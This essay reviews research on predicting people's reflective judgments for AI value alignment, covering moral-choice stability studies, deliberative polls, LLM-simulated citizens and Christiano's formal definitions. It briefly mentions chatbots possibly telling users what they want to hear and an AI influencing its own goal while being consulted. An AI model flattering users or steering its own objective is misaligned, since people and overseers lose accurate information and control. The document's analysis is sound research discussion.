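Evans and colleagues concluded that their data was unlikely to be a good testing ground. Slow answers were more accurate than quick ones, but by less than they had hoped. They also couldn't distinguish differences between players from noise. They ranked players by accuracy on half of the Fermi data and checked the ranking on the other half, and found that the top two thirds might all be equally skilled. This helps explain why a program that ignored players' identities did as well as any other. Each game had fewer than 2,500 questions, too few for the programs to learn to predict from a question's wording whether people would find it hard.

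*Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments*, a later set of slides about the project, lists the same problems and returns to the original report's suggestion to record the steps people take while deliberating, such as their web searches and stated reasoning. Wurgaft and colleagues' automated transcripts have since made this much cheaper.

Evans and colleagues also recommended tasks in which a little more work produces a slightly better answer, and questions that aren't only about facts. Such questions would bring the research closer to preferences, but they would remove the easiest way to check whether slow answers are better. A program could learn to predict slow answers accurately without anyone knowing whether they deserved more weight than quick ones.

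### Repeated moral judgments

If people's answers change even when they learn nothing new, a later answer may differ from an earlier one without being better. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, tested for such changes by asking people which of two imaginary patients should receive the only available kidney. Their two studies, with 30 and 82 participants, repeated some pairs of patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Individuals almost never changed their answers about pairs on which nearly everyone agreed, but for controversial pairs they departed from their own more common answer about 10 to 18 per cent of the time.

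Participants in the second study saw a confirmation window after each choice and went back in fewer than 2 per cent of cases. Asking people straight away whether they were sure would have missed most of the instability in their choices.

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the experiment with more people and examined how the changes would affect an AI system trained on the answers. Of 1,410 participants, 404 gave valid answers in at least three of the five sessions. The sessions were about two days apart, and each contained 60 pairs of patients. Six pairs appeared twice in every session, with the patients' positions and the order of their details shuffled.

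The researchers described each patient by eight features, including years of life gained, time on the waiting list, dependents and past violent crimes. In one of the easier pairs, the first patient would gain five more years of life, but the second was better on the other seven features. In the hardest pairs, each patient was better on four features. On average, participants gave something other than their usual answer about 6 per cent of the time for the most stable pairs and 20 per cent for the least stable.

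For comparison, someone who tossed a coin each time would score between 34 and 38 per cent, depending on how many sessions she completed. But the measure can't distinguish a change of mind from noise. Someone who chose the first patient in her first five answers and the second in her last five would score 50 per cent, worse than if she had tossed a coin, even though she might have changed her mind once for a good reason.

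Answers were less stable when the participant's other choices implied that she valued the two patients about equally, when she seemed to weigh many features, and when she took longer to answer. Keswani and colleagues argue that these patterns show more than random noise. I don't think they do, because a drift-diffusion model with a fixed preference predicts the first and third. With a threshold of 1, a person whose drift is always 0.7 picks her less preferred option 20 per cent of the time and takes nearly twice as long as someone with a drift of 2. Noisy answers could also make a person seem to weigh more features than she does.

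A second measure gives better evidence of real change. The researchers fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session and compared the models' predictions. The predictions agreed less when the sessions were further apart, which wouldn't happen if noise of a constant size were the only cause of disagreement. However, the correlation was weak (−0.12).

They then divided participants at the median on both measures.

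| Group | People | What changed over the sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Stable answers, stable model | 147 | Relied more on their most important feature |
| Stable answers, changing model | 49 | Same trend, from a more complex start |
| Unstable answers, stable model | 55 | Little; kept using many features |
| Unstable answers, changing model | 153 | Changed the weights of many features |

The trend in the first two groups has at least two explanations. People may have got tired and stopped reading everything, in which case their early answers are better evidence of what they think. Or they may have worked out what mattered to them, in which case their later answers are. The choices fit both explanations, so Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers also need records of people's reasons.

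The instability also affected models trained on the answers. A neural network based on the Bradley-Terry model, trained separately for each person, had an error rate 16 percentage points higher in the least stable group than in the most stable. The language model GPT-2, trained on everyone's answers together, had a difference of only 5 points, but GPT-2 made more errors than the personal models in every group. In the least stable group, the personal models' errors also rose with the number of questions since training in three of four tests, and the fourth result narrowly missed significance.

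Some of these errors are unavoidable. If someone gives her less common answer one time in five at random, no program can predict her answer to that question more than 80 per cent of the time. A program that always predicted her usual answer would be marked wrong whenever she gave the other one, even though its prediction might describe her view better than her latest choice does. The rise in errors over time is more worrying, because it suggests that some people's views, or their ways of answering, had changed since the program learned them.

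### The effect of an enforced delay

Extra time sometimes moves people's answers in a consistent direction. *Moral Appraisals Guide Intuitive Legal Determinations* (Flanagan, de Almeida and colleagues, 2023) examines how people decide whether someone has broken a rule. For example, a flat might have a "no shoes" rule to keep the floor clean. A visitor in brand-new shoes breaks the rule's wording but not its purpose, and a visitor with filthy bare feet does the opposite.

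Some participants had to answer within four seconds, while others had to wait 15 seconds before answering. Under time pressure, the share of people who said the rule had been broken rose by about 48 percentage points when its wording was violated and by 39 when its purpose was violated. After the delay, the increases were 66 and 24 points. More time therefore made people rely more on the rule's wording and less on its purpose.

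The delay may not have been the only cause, because the people who waited also had to justify their answers in a short paragraph. A verdict is easier to justify by quoting the rule than by explaining its spirit, much as the students in Wilson and colleagues' study found it easier to say what was good about a funny poster than about a Monet. An experiment that varied the delay and the justification separately would show how much each contributed.

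The direction of the effect also depends on the question. *Intuition and Moral Decision-Making* reports an experiment in which about 1,100 people judged moral dilemmas either under time pressure or after a delay. They gave the utilitarian answer, which favours the best overall outcome, 48.6 per cent of the time under pressure and 45.3 per cent after a delay, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. If a program learned how time changes people's verdicts about rules, we would have no reason to expect the same change in these dilemmas.

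A developer might try to predict someone's slower judgment by having a language model think for longer on her behalf. Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2026), in *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, provide some evidence about whether this would work, although they studied average judgments and did not try to predict any individual's later answer. They first told models either to answer within four seconds or to reflect for 15 seconds, but neither instruction changed how much computation the models did. Two of the eight models changed the weight they gave to both wording and purpose in the same direction as people did. The others did not shift or matched people only in part, and some gave purpose more weight when told to reflect.

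Nunes and colleagues then varied how much five newer models reasoned before answering. Three showed no detectable change. As Claude Sonnet 5 reasoned more, the wording of the rule affected its answers less, whereas it affected people's answers more after a delay. The study tested whether models understand rules, and Nunes and colleagues count ignoring an irrelevant deadline as a sign of understanding. But the results suggest that having a model reason longer is a poor way to predict what people would judge after more time.

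### When a later answer is a better one

For a Fermi question, we can check the later answer against the facts. When a question has no correct answer, the best reason to trust a later judgment is usually that something identifiable has improved, such as a false belief being corrected or an overlooked option being noticed. Fred's second request for a box would be better than his first if he had looked inside between the two. The kidney sessions gave people no new facts about the patients, so coming later is not by itself a reason to prefer an answer. If a participant chose the first patient in seven of ten showings, with no pattern in the order, those seven answers are better evidence of her view than her last answer.

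A lasting change is harder to assess. A developer could show the person her earlier and later answers, with any reasons she gave, and ask which she stands by. Keswani and colleagues suggest pointing out inconsistencies to people whose answers vary. If she says that she was tired in the last session, the developer could discount that session. If she says that she had come to see waiting time as a matter of fairness, the later answers deserve more weight. Her verdict is also a judgment made at a particular time, so it would be worth asking again on another day, without labelling either set of answers as the considered one.

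Even this might not settle the case of the rules, because the quick answers there reflected more than carelessness. In one experiment, Flanagan and colleagues gave some rules good purposes and others immoral ones. A household's ban on touching outsiders, for example, was meant either to prevent infection or to preserve the family's racial purity. On a seven-point scale, people's agreement that a rule had been broken was 2.0 points higher when the conduct violated a good purpose, but only 0.35 points higher, a statistically insignificant difference, when it violated an immoral one. People's moral view of the conduct seems to explain much of this gap, and time to reflect makes that view influence the verdict less. The slow answers might therefore suit someone who wants rules applied predictably, while the quick ones might reveal more about what people think is right.

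Professionals can also reach conflicting judgments after deliberating. Roderick Jones, an Australian, applied for Irish citizenship, which required a year's "continuous residence" in Ireland. In 2019, the High Court consulted a dictionary and decided that even a day trip abroad would break the year. The Court of Appeal called this reading overly literal and allowed up to six weeks of foreign travel. Anyone training a program to predict what people decide after careful thought would need to choose which court's decision to use as the example.

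## Predicting opinions after a deliberative poll

In a *deliberative poll*, organisers survey a random sample of people, give them balanced information and time to discuss it, and then repeat the survey. The political scientist James Fishkin developed the method in the 1980s to estimate what the public would think about an issue if everyone had the time and resources to consider it properly.

*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) describes the usual procedure for a deliberative poll. Participants fill in a survey, then receive briefing materials that the organisers have vetted for balance. They discuss the proposals in randomly assigned small groups and question experts who disagree with one another, then fill in the survey again. Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab has run more than 150 of these polls.

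The second survey measures a modest kind of idealised preference, formed under conditions the organisers can state exactly, such as the briefing, the experts and the number of days. Deliberation can correct mistakes like Fred's. For example, someone who opposes a power station because she is misinformed about its waste can learn the facts and change her answer. Because the sample is random, the result also predicts how the rest of the population would answer after the same process. But people who agree to spend several days discussing energy policy may differ from those who refuse, and comparing the two groups' answers to the first survey reveals only the differences that the survey covers.

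### America in One Room

In 2019, 526 registered US voters took part in a deliberative poll called America in One Room. NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, recruited them through a random sample of addresses. Their briefing covered immigration, healthcare, the economy, the environment and foreign policy. One survey question was whether the government should give every adult $1,000 a month.

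*Before You Poll with LLMs* (Wali and Tayyab, 2026) analysed responses to five statements about "those people", which in context meant the opposing party. Participants rated from 0 to 10 how far they agreed that, for instance, those people don't know enough. Average hostility fell by 0.21 points (95 per cent confidence interval 0.09 to 0.33). It fell by 0.37 among Republicans, 0.26 among independents and 0.07 among Democrats. The overall fall is probably real, but it is only about a fiftieth of the scale, and it is unclear whom the 200 independents had in mind.

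Democrats and Republicans also moved closer together on policy. Hewitt and colleagues examined proposals from this poll and three later ones in the United States, and found that the gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican shrank by 0.31 points.

Opinions might have shifted anyway between the two surveys, because of the news or because people had already answered the questions once. A control group, whose members answer the surveys without attending, helps to rule this out. *Modelling Meta-Agreement through Deliberation* (Sahrani, 2025) condenses each person's policy answers into an ideology score and reports no significant change in the control group. So the event probably caused the changes in participants' policy views. But the comparison can't separate the effects of the briefing, the experts and the conversations, since participants were exposed to all three.

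### The Shin-Kori reactors

In 2017, a South Korean panel of 471 people considered whether to resume or halt construction of two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026) compares three waves of the panel's survey. The percentages below exclude undecided participants.

| Survey | Timing | Favoured resuming |
|---|---|---|
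| Wave 1 | Before any information | 57.0% |
| Wave 3 | After presentations and study materials | 59.3% |
| Wave 4 | After a three-day deliberative session | 59.2% |

These figures show little change because they exclude undecided panel members, who fell from 35.8 per cent of the panel in wave 1 to 3.3 per cent in wave 4. As a share of the whole panel, support for resuming construction rose from about 37 to 57 per cent, and support for halting it rose from about 28 to 39 per cent. The panel recommended resuming construction.

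The main visible effect was therefore that people made up their minds. The undecided may have divided roughly five to three in favour of resuming while everyone else kept their positions, or many people may have changed sides in ways that cancelled out. The committee that ran the poll released individual answers only from the first wave, so outsiders can't tell which happened. It is also unclear whether the undecided third discovered a preference they already had or formed one during the process.

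### Leike's proposal to simulate deliberation

In March 2023 the AI researcher Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, suggested using language models to extend the results of human deliberation to questions that no panel had discussed. A reasonably representative panel costs hundreds of thousands of dollars and takes weeks or months, he notes in *사회적가치도입을위한제안*, the Korean translation of his essay on importing society's values into AI (Leike, 2023). AI developers face millions of questions about values, such as what a chatbot should say when someone asks about abortion. Technology companies were mostly settling these questions by themselves.

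Under the proposal, developers would first collect such questions from chatbot conversations, leaving out purely factual or mathematical ones. They would then pay people from varied backgrounds to deliberate on them, and record everything. AI assistants would find and explain information so participants could concentrate on what they valued. Each participant would also write a page or two about the experiences and convictions behind their views, because people in the same demographic group often disagree.

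The developers would next train a language model to imitate each participant, given her background. To answer a new question, they would give copies of the model different backgrounds, have them debate the question, and then combine their conclusions. The copies might argue until they reached a compromise, or vote. Leike also suggests rerunning the debate with a different set of participants to see whether the conclusion changes.

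He imagines a button beside each of ChatGPT's answers that a user could press to object. This would start a simulated debate about whether the answer was appropriate, which the user could read or join. If the simulated panel disagreed with ChatGPT, the case could go to human reviewers and then into the training data.

Leike considers three ways to tell whether the imitation works. The usual training measure, how well the model predicts the next word, mostly reflects people's wording. Participants could instead score how faithfully the model represents them. Comparing the decisions of simulated panels with those of real ones is the best test but also the most expensive. He would keep running real panels as a check and leave important decisions to people.

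Leike lists several drawbacks. Language models pick up stereotypes from their training data, the method of combining opinions could determine the result, and nobody is accountable when a simulated panel decides badly. He also says that it was technically difficult to make simulated participants learn about a topic and change their minds as people do. Hard questions require well-informed participants, but people's values tend to change as they become more educated and think more critically. Leike doesn't know how to make the simulated participants smarter without changing their values. Educating Yudkowsky's hunter-gatherer raises the same problem.

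Leike calls the proposal a concrete step towards coherent extrapolated volition, since it would teach an AI how people think about questions of value. It would fall well short of that goal because the simulated participants are meant to represent people as they are now. When human values changed, developers would have to record new deliberations. Leike accepts that this limits moral progress to the speed at which people make it.

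*Can LLMs advance democratic values?* (2024) argues for keeping language models well away from formal democratic decisions, while using them to help citizens find information and hold their leaders to account. Leike's plan is compatible with this as long as the simulated panels only supply provisional answers. It would be less compatible if a company relied on the panels to decide what everyone's chatbot may say and rarely checked the results with real people.

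### Simulated citizens and the real panel

Jang and colleagues made the kind of comparison that Leike thought most informative. For each of six language models, they created 498 simulated citizens from the records of respondents to the first Shin-Kori survey. They chose the records to match the panel in initial opinion, sex and age. Each simulated citizen had one respondent's age, sex, province, occupation and party, but not that respondent's answer about the reactors.

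The simulated citizens answered the survey, read short summaries of both sides' arguments, and answered again. They then debated for three rounds in 83 groups of six. In a second version, which the researchers call a sealed monologue, each citizen also spoke three times but saw only its own earlier contributions. The table shows the percentage in favour of resuming construction among those that chose a side.

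| | Before information | After information | After debate | After monologue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57.0 | 59.3 | 59.2 | – |
| GPT-6-sol | 47.0 | 41.0 | 44.2 | 45.8 |
| GPT-6-luna | 69.5 | 63.3 | 45.0 | 47.6 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 43.2 | 38.6 | 49.1 | 47.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 | 28.7 | 34.0 | 30.6 | 27.9 |
| Claude-Haiku-5.5 | 51.4 | 34.7 | 36.9 | 45.6 |
| Qwen-3.8-flash | 89.0 | 61.4 | 43.0 | 48.6 |

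After the debate, all six models had a majority for halting construction, whereas the real panel favoured resuming it. The closest model was ten points away from the real result. Assuming that the panel's first answers would not change would have given an error of about two points.

When two groups of real respondents, such as men and women, differed by more than five points in the first survey, the simulated groups usually differed in the same direction. But the simulated percentages for individual groups were wrong by 10 to 32 points on average, depending on the model.

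The debates and monologues also produced similar results, with final percentages differing by at most nine points. In four of the six models, the monologue ended nearer to the real panel. In a separate test, the researchers gave simulated citizens an argument against their current position and varied only its stated source. Depending on the model, 10 to 57 per cent switched sides when the researchers attributed the argument to another participant, compared with 81 to 93 per cent when they presented the same words as the simulated citizen's own previous statement. In every model, attributing the argument to another participant persuaded fewer simulated citizens than naming no source.

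Some of these models' training data may have included coverage of the poll, and all six could state its outcome when asked directly. Jang and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with an invented name for the plant. This brought no model more than two points closer to the panel, and it moved three further away. Telling each simulated citizen how the real respondent had first answered helped, mainly because most then took the same side, but the final results were still 5 to 16 points too low.

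A person reading the debates might not notice a problem. In other experiments, on eight Korean policy questions, simulated citizens gave reasons, responded to one another and often changed position. Yet groups in which nobody changed position scored about as well on measures of discussion quality as groups in which almost half did. On six of the seven questions tested this way with GPT-6-sol, groups ended with much the same opinions whether they started unanimously for a position, unanimously against it or evenly split.

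One explanation is that a model's own leanings pull every participant in the same direction. Pokharel and Dantu (2026), in *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, found signs of such a pull when groups of three simulated agents diagnosed diseases from symptoms. With Llama 3.1 70B, the agents' confidence in the correct disease often rose above any agent's starting level, which couldn't happen if they were only averaging their opinions. Assuming that each agent had a hidden belief also improved predictions of new debates, but it made them worse for another model, gpt-oss-20b, so the pull isn't universal. The pull might be useful in diagnosis, where there is a right answer, but a simulation of Korean opinion should follow Koreans' leanings and not the model's.

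Jang and colleagues note that their short debates left out the expert presentations, question sessions and moderators of the real event. They also switched off the models' extended reasoning. More importantly, they did not test Leike's whole proposal, because they gave each simulated citizen five facts instead of a page or two of background and didn't train the models on recorded deliberations. Such training might make simulated participants respond to one another more as people do. Still, the results show that prompting an existing model to play a citizen simulates deliberation poorly, and that a lively transcript is not evidence that the simulation works.

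### Simulated voters and the same briefing

Wali and Tayyab compared how people and simulated voters changed their opinions after receiving the same information. They simulated the participants in America in One Room, describing each by 13 characteristics, including party, income and state. The models answered the survey questions once without the briefing and once with it, and had no access to their earlier answers. The table shows the average change in hostility towards the opposing party. A negative number means hostility fell.

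| | Change | Kind of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Real participants | −0.21 | |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.50 | Reversal: wrong direction |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −1.36 | Overshoot: right direction, too large |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −1.04 | Overshoot |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −1.42 | Overshoot |
| DeepSeek V3 | +0.02 | Rigidity: almost no change |

Here too, predicting that nobody would change would have been more accurate than any of the models. GPT-5.1 reversed the direction of human change on four of the five questions about the opposing party, and its simulated Democrats, Republicans and independents all moved the wrong way. This is the most serious kind of error, because an official who relied on the model would conclude that balanced information makes voters more hostile. The model reversed the direction less often on policy, on 12 of 47 questions.

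The researchers then replaced the political briefing with encyclopedia articles about pasta, gardening and chess. Hostility fell by 0.75 points with both GPT-5.1 and Gemini, more than three times the drop among real people after days of deliberation. Articles on these subjects shouldn't make partisans less hostile to their opponents, which suggests that much of the apparent change comes from adding text to the prompt, whatever its subject. Compared with the irrelevant articles, the political briefing raised hostility by 1.25 points with GPT-5.1 and lowered it by 0.61 with Gemini.

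Wali and Tayyab think that the models act out a stereotype of the voter instead of working through the information, and that political content triggers this. When they named the party in each question, the voters simulated by GPT-5.1 grew more critical of the other party after the briefing, while those simulated by Gemini grew more critical of their own. A general tendency to become more or less agreeable is hard to square with this pattern. But they acknowledge that they can't tell from the answers alone how a model produced them.

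The comparison is also uneven because the real participants had discussions and expert sessions as well as a briefing, so even a perfect simulation of someone who only read the briefing might not have matched them. Letting the simulated voters see one another's responses reduced GPT-5.1's error from +0.50 to +0.17, but increased Gemini's change to 18 times the human change. The five models are no longer the newest, although Jang and colleagues found comparable failures in more recent ones.

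### Comparing chatbots with deliberative polls

Real people could also discuss an issue with a chatbot and then report their own opinions. DeliberationBench, which Hewitt and colleagues published in March 2026, tests whether such conversations move people in the same direction as a deliberative poll. They took 65 proposals on 12 topics from four US polls: the 2019 America in One Room, its successors on climate and on democratic reform, and a 2023 Meta-commissioned forum about chatbots. Each poll had between 393 and 962 US participants.

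They then recruited 4,088 Americans online. Each person rated the proposals on one topic, talked to one of six chatbots, and rated the proposals again. Three quarters discussed the topic with the chatbot, while the rest, the control group, talked about travel. The policy conversations lasted ten minutes on average, and about 44 per cent of the people who had them said their views had changed.

For each proposal, the researchers compared the average change after a conversation with the average change in the original poll. Proposals that had gained support in the polls tended to gain support in the conversations too. This association was statistically significant for both the America in One Room proposals (p = 0.02) and the chatbot proposals (p = 0.01), but it did not appear in the control group. The control result is especially important for the chatbot proposals, since using a chatbot might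 change what people think about chatbots.

This result is more encouraging than the experiments with simulated citizens, because real people were changing their own minds. But the changes matched those in the polls only in direction. In the polls, participants' opinions became less spread out and the gap between the parties shrank. After the conversations, opinions were slightly more spread out and the gap between the parties was about the same (+0.03, p = 0.71). Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the chatbots may have told people what they wanted to hear, though they didn't test this. A simpler possible explanation is that people talking to a chatbot don't meet anyone from the other party.

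The researchers propose the benchmark as a way to judge whether a chatbot's influence is acceptable without first agreeing on which opinions are right. They advise developers not to train models to match it, and they admit that a chatbot could influence people better than a poll did, for example by supplying a fact missing from the briefing. The benchmark would count that as a failure. It also goes out of date, and the researchers left out immigration because the relevant facts had changed since the last poll.

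### Briefings, moderators and group pressure

The quality of the benchmark depends on the polls behind it, and people other than the participants influence a poll's result. Experts decide what goes into the briefing. A summary of the arguments for and against a reactor might include the damage from an accident but leave out what happens to a town when construction stops. Reviewers from both sides can catch an obvious slant, but they won't catch an omission that neither side thought of. Hewitt and colleagues defend deliberative polling, yet concede that nobody can choose the material from a "view from nowhere".

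Moderators also have influence, because they can decide who speaks next and when to move on. Then there are the other participants. A common model of how groups influence opinion, named after the statistician Morris DeGroot, has each person repeatedly replace her opinion with a weighted average of everyone's:

new opinion of person i = Σ (weight i gives to j) × (opinion of j).

Suppose Ann rates a proposal 2 out of 10 and Bill rates it 8. If each weights their own opinion at 0.8 and the other's at 0.2, Ann moves to 3.2 and Bill to 6.8. The gap shrinks from 6 to 3.6, although neither has heard an argument.

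Sahrani fitted a version of this model to the America in One Room data and tried different rules for the weights. A rule based on people's ego fitted the recorded changes better than one based on how much they knew. The model reproduced only some of the patterns in the data, so this is limited support for the worry that the best-informed participants aren't the most persuasive.

The design partly answers these objections. Participants hear from experts on opposing sides, so no single expert controls the information. The final result comes from each person's own survey answers, so a group doesn't have to agree on a verdict. Organisers also assign people to groups at random, which lets them measure the effect of the group. If the groups' final opinions differ by more than chance would produce, something within the groups was responsible, such as a forceful member or a particular moderator.

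Correlation between the opinions of group members also makes the result less precise. Suppose 500 people deliberate in groups of ten, and the correlation between the final opinions of people in the same group is 0.1. The variance of the average opinion is then 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9 times as large as it would be if the opinions were independent, so the 500 people provide about as much information as 263 people with independent opinions.

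Random assignment can't reveal the influence of a briefing that everyone read. Organisers could test for this influence by having two teams each write a briefing that both sides accept as fair, then giving each briefing to half the groups. If the two halves ended with different opinions, the result would show *path dependence*, meaning that it depended on the order or manner in which people encountered the facts and arguments. There would then be no single answer to what the public would think after deliberation.

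### When a changed opinion is a better one

Even if a process were free of these influences, that wouldn't show that people's later opinions were better. Hewitt and colleagues point to research by Fishkin and others, including a Danish poll about the euro, in which participants knew more after deliberating. They also argue that participants change their minds mainly because they recognise reasons they endorse, so the process respects their autonomy. And because people with opposing views take part, the process doesn't favour one side from the start.

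The most convincing of these replies is that participants gained knowledge, because that is an improvement. It would be stronger if those who learned the most were also the ones who changed their opinions. If people learned facts about reactors but changed their opinions because they liked the person sitting next to them, the gain in knowledge would be no reason to favour the new opinions.

Reduced polarisation is much weaker evidence that anyone's judgment has improved. Ann and Bill moved closer together just by averaging, and people under social pressure would do the same. Agreement may still be useful to a government that has to act. An unchanged result doesn't show that deliberation was pointless, since many Shin-Kori panellists may have kept their original position and ended up with better reasons for it.

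Researchers can partly check whether reasons caused the changes of opinion. They could ask participants which arguments changed their minds, although the answers might be no more reliable than those of the shoppers who defended a jam they hadn't chosen. They could also repeat the survey months later, when participants are back in their usual company. An opinion based on a fact about reactor safety should last as long as the person remembers and believes the fact, while one that came from wanting to fit in with the group would probably fade.

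Some disagreements would remain after all of these checks. Two panellists could agree on the estimates of cost and accident risk but disagree about how much risk is acceptable. Hewitt and colleagues also note that the ideal behind deliberative polling comes from Western liberal democracy, and that people in communitarian or Confucian traditions may have a different idea of what counts as a good influence on someone's opinions. They might not accept the result of even a well-run deliberative poll as what they would want on reflection.

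## Two formal definitions of what a person would want

A deliberative poll measures what people think after a few days and one briefing. Nobody can hold a poll that lasts for centuries or covers every relevant fact, so anyone who wants an AI to act on what a person would think under those conditions has to define the result without observing it. One proposal defines it by supposing the person has more time, and another by supposing she has more information. Both are precise enough for us to check their consequences.

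### A person with centuries to think

*A formalization of indirect normativity* (Christiano, 2012) defines a goal for an AI by describing how someone would arrive at it. *Indirect normativity* is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for giving an AI a method of finding the right values instead of the values themselves.

The definition starts with a mathematical model of the brain of one person, here called Clara, that specifies how she would respond to anything she might experience. It then mathematically describes a setting where the modelled Clara has centuries to think and a computer of practically unlimited power, which she could use to test arguments or to run copies of herself and debate with them. When she has finished, she writes down a utility function, U, which assigns a number to every possible future. The AI's goal is to maximize U in the real world.

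U has an exact meaning even if nobody ever runs any of this. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023), an essay critical of the proposal, compares U to the number of primes below 2^(2^100). No computer could count these primes, and we will probably never know the last digit of the total. But we can estimate the total very accurately using a theorem about how thinly primes are spread, which implies that roughly one in every 8.8 × 10^29 numbers below that limit is prime.

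An AI's knowledge of U could be similarly uneven. Clara's friends don't need to simulate her brain to know that she wouldn't want her house burned down, and an AI could begin with the same sort of evidence, by watching her, asking her questions and reading what other people have concluded after long thought. It would then weigh each utility function she might write by how likely she is to write it:

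score of an action = Σ P(Clara would write U_j) × (expected U_j if the AI takes the action).

Suppose the AI thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that Clara would want a continent left wild and a 40 per cent chance that she would want it settled. An irreversible decision scores 10 if it matches what she would want and 0 otherwise, while waiting, which keeps both options open, scores 8 either way. Leaving the continent wild forever then has an expected score of 6, settling it has 4, and waiting has 8, so the AI waits. But if waiting scored only 5, the AI would leave the continent wild forever, despite a 40 per cent chance of being wrong.

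All the functions must also share a scale, such as 0 to 10. If Clara could write any number, a one-in-a-million chance that she would write a billion would add 1,000 to the sum and outweigh the other terms.

### What could go wrong at each step

Any model of a brain leaves things out, and *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* argues that each omission is implicitly an ethical decision. It gives the example of hunger. Hungry people are less charitable and think less clearly, which is a reason to leave hunger out, but knowing what it is to be hungry may be part of why people care about those who are. Small inaccuracies also become more likely to cause serious errors the longer the simulation runs. If the model had a one-in-a-million chance each simulated day of departing permanently from how Clara would really think, it would have about a 10 per cent chance of doing so within 300 years.

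Someone also has to choose Clara. A person who reasons poorly might make no progress no matter how long she deliberated, and most people would object to letting a stranger's conclusions govern their future.

The setting has its own dangers. Centuries alone could drive Clara mad, and if she spent them with copies of herself, they could all get stuck in the same errors, which an outsider would notice. Her computer is also powerful enough to be dangerous. If she built a badly designed AI to help her think, it might end up writing U in her place. If she simulated the AI that is going to pursue U and took its advice, that AI could influence its own goal. She could lower this risk by avoiding it until she understood how to consult it safely, but the definition can't guarantee that she would. Different settings might also lead her to different conclusions, which is a problem for any attempt to extrapolate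 one person's volition.

Even if Clara is sensible, the function U she writes down could be slightly wrong. According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good guide once someone optimises hard for it. If U gave too little weight to variety, a powerful AI might fill the future with copies of the same pleasant afternoon. A person who made that mistake in her own life would get bored and change her mind, but the AI would have no reason to change course, because it optimises U as written, even where Clara meant something else.

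Finally, the AI has to make decisions before it has worked out much about U. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) considers asking a system to find out which decision-making rules people would have chosen with more time. It points out that people would first have to trust the system's existing rules enough to let it answer. Christiano is less worried in *Indirect decision theory*. He defines U(w) as how good he would judge a world w to be after idealised reflection, and writes that he isn't yet convinced that people can't delegate decision theory to an AI as well. That might work for an AI whose early mistakes are small and reversible, but it is harder to believe that it would work for one that acts on the whole world from its first day.

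Christiano claimed only that the 2012 definition was, to his knowledge, the first precisely specified goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions. He didn't consider it an adequate solution. This is a low standard, but most precisely specified goals, such as maximising the number of smiling faces, don't meet it. Clara's definition would lead to terrible consequences only if some step went wrong.

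*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* objects that the proposal replaces the question of what is right with how long to run the simulation, and that nobody has useful intuitions about the second question. The objection matters less if Clara's answer eventually stops changing, so that she would write the same function after 300 years as after 3,000. The essay grants that her views might settle, and that good values might be so conspicuous that almost anyone would find them eventually, but it argues against staking the future on this. Christiano, who called the definition inadequate for his own reasons, presumably wouldn't do so either.

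### Choices that a definition by time has to make

The phrase "what she would want after more thought" doesn't specify who does the thinking, in what medium, for how long, or what the thinking produces. Existing proposals differ widely on these points.

One of them is a later model of Christiano's, from *Humans Consulting HCH*. In it, a person has a machine that answers any question exactly as she would. The person it imitates also has such a machine, and so on without end. Someone deciding whether to move abroad could ask the machine separately about the climate, the work and her parents' health, and each imitation could split its question further. The essay calls this the best precisely specified model of a person's enlightened judgment, but also "pretty problematic".

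| | Who deliberates | Medium | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberative poll | A random sample of people | Real conversation | Days | Survey answers |
| Forecast of next week's answer | One person | A program's prediction | A week | An answer to one question |
| Christiano's 2012 definition | One person and any copies she makes | A mathematical model of her brain | Centuries | A utility function |
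| HCH | One person and endless imitations of her | Question-answering machines | No fixed limit | An answer or an action |

The medium matters partly because a program can get an answer without thinking as a person does. The programs that Evans and colleagues used to predict slow judgments didn't imitate anyone's reasoning. People can check such a forecast by waiting a week, but nobody can check a forecast of what Clara would write after centuries. An AI that imitated her thinking step by step would at least leave a record people could inspect, but it would take much longer to run and copy her bad habits as well as her good ones.

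A result can also be explicit or implicit. Clara's is explicit because she writes her values down. HCH can give an implicit one. If someone asks it to arrange a meeting, it does so in the way all the imitations together think best, without writing down a ranking of outcomes. An explicit result is easier to examine, but that helps only if people can understand it, and the real Clara might be unable to understand a utility function that took centuries to write. With a forecast of next week's answer, by contrast, the person can read what she is likely to say, think about it, and ask for another forecast, so her real views develop along with the predicted ones.

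The time available for deliberation also depends on whether a group's AI has rivals. Without rivals, the group could let the deliberation run for as long as it liked, but in a race it would need usable answers early. It might then settle for a rough result that was good enough to keep people safe, and leave them to work out the rest later. A definition would have to do much less to produce that result than to produce a complete utility function.

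### A definition by added information

Fred needed only a fact about a box, and he couldn't have learned it by thinking for centuries. *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2026) defines what someone would want if she knew as much as the person or AI advising her. Its approach is based on how much a piece of information is worth to her.

Let U(x) be how well option x turns out for her, which depends on facts she may not know. Without further information, she takes the option with the highest expected utility, x₀. After learning I, she takes the option that now looks best, x_I. If she paid a price p, the true value of the information is

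V(I) = U(x_I) − U(x₀) − p.

She can only estimate V, and her estimate depends on what she knows. Her estimate after reading I, and nothing else, is its *ex-post value*. Its *fully informed value* is the expectation of V given K, where K is everything the adviser knows:

fully informed value of I = E[U(x_I) − U(x₀) − p | K].

The ex-post value is never lower than −p, because someone who has just read I thinks x_I is at least as good as x₀. Free information therefore always looks harmless to the person who has just read it, even though its fully informed value can be negative.

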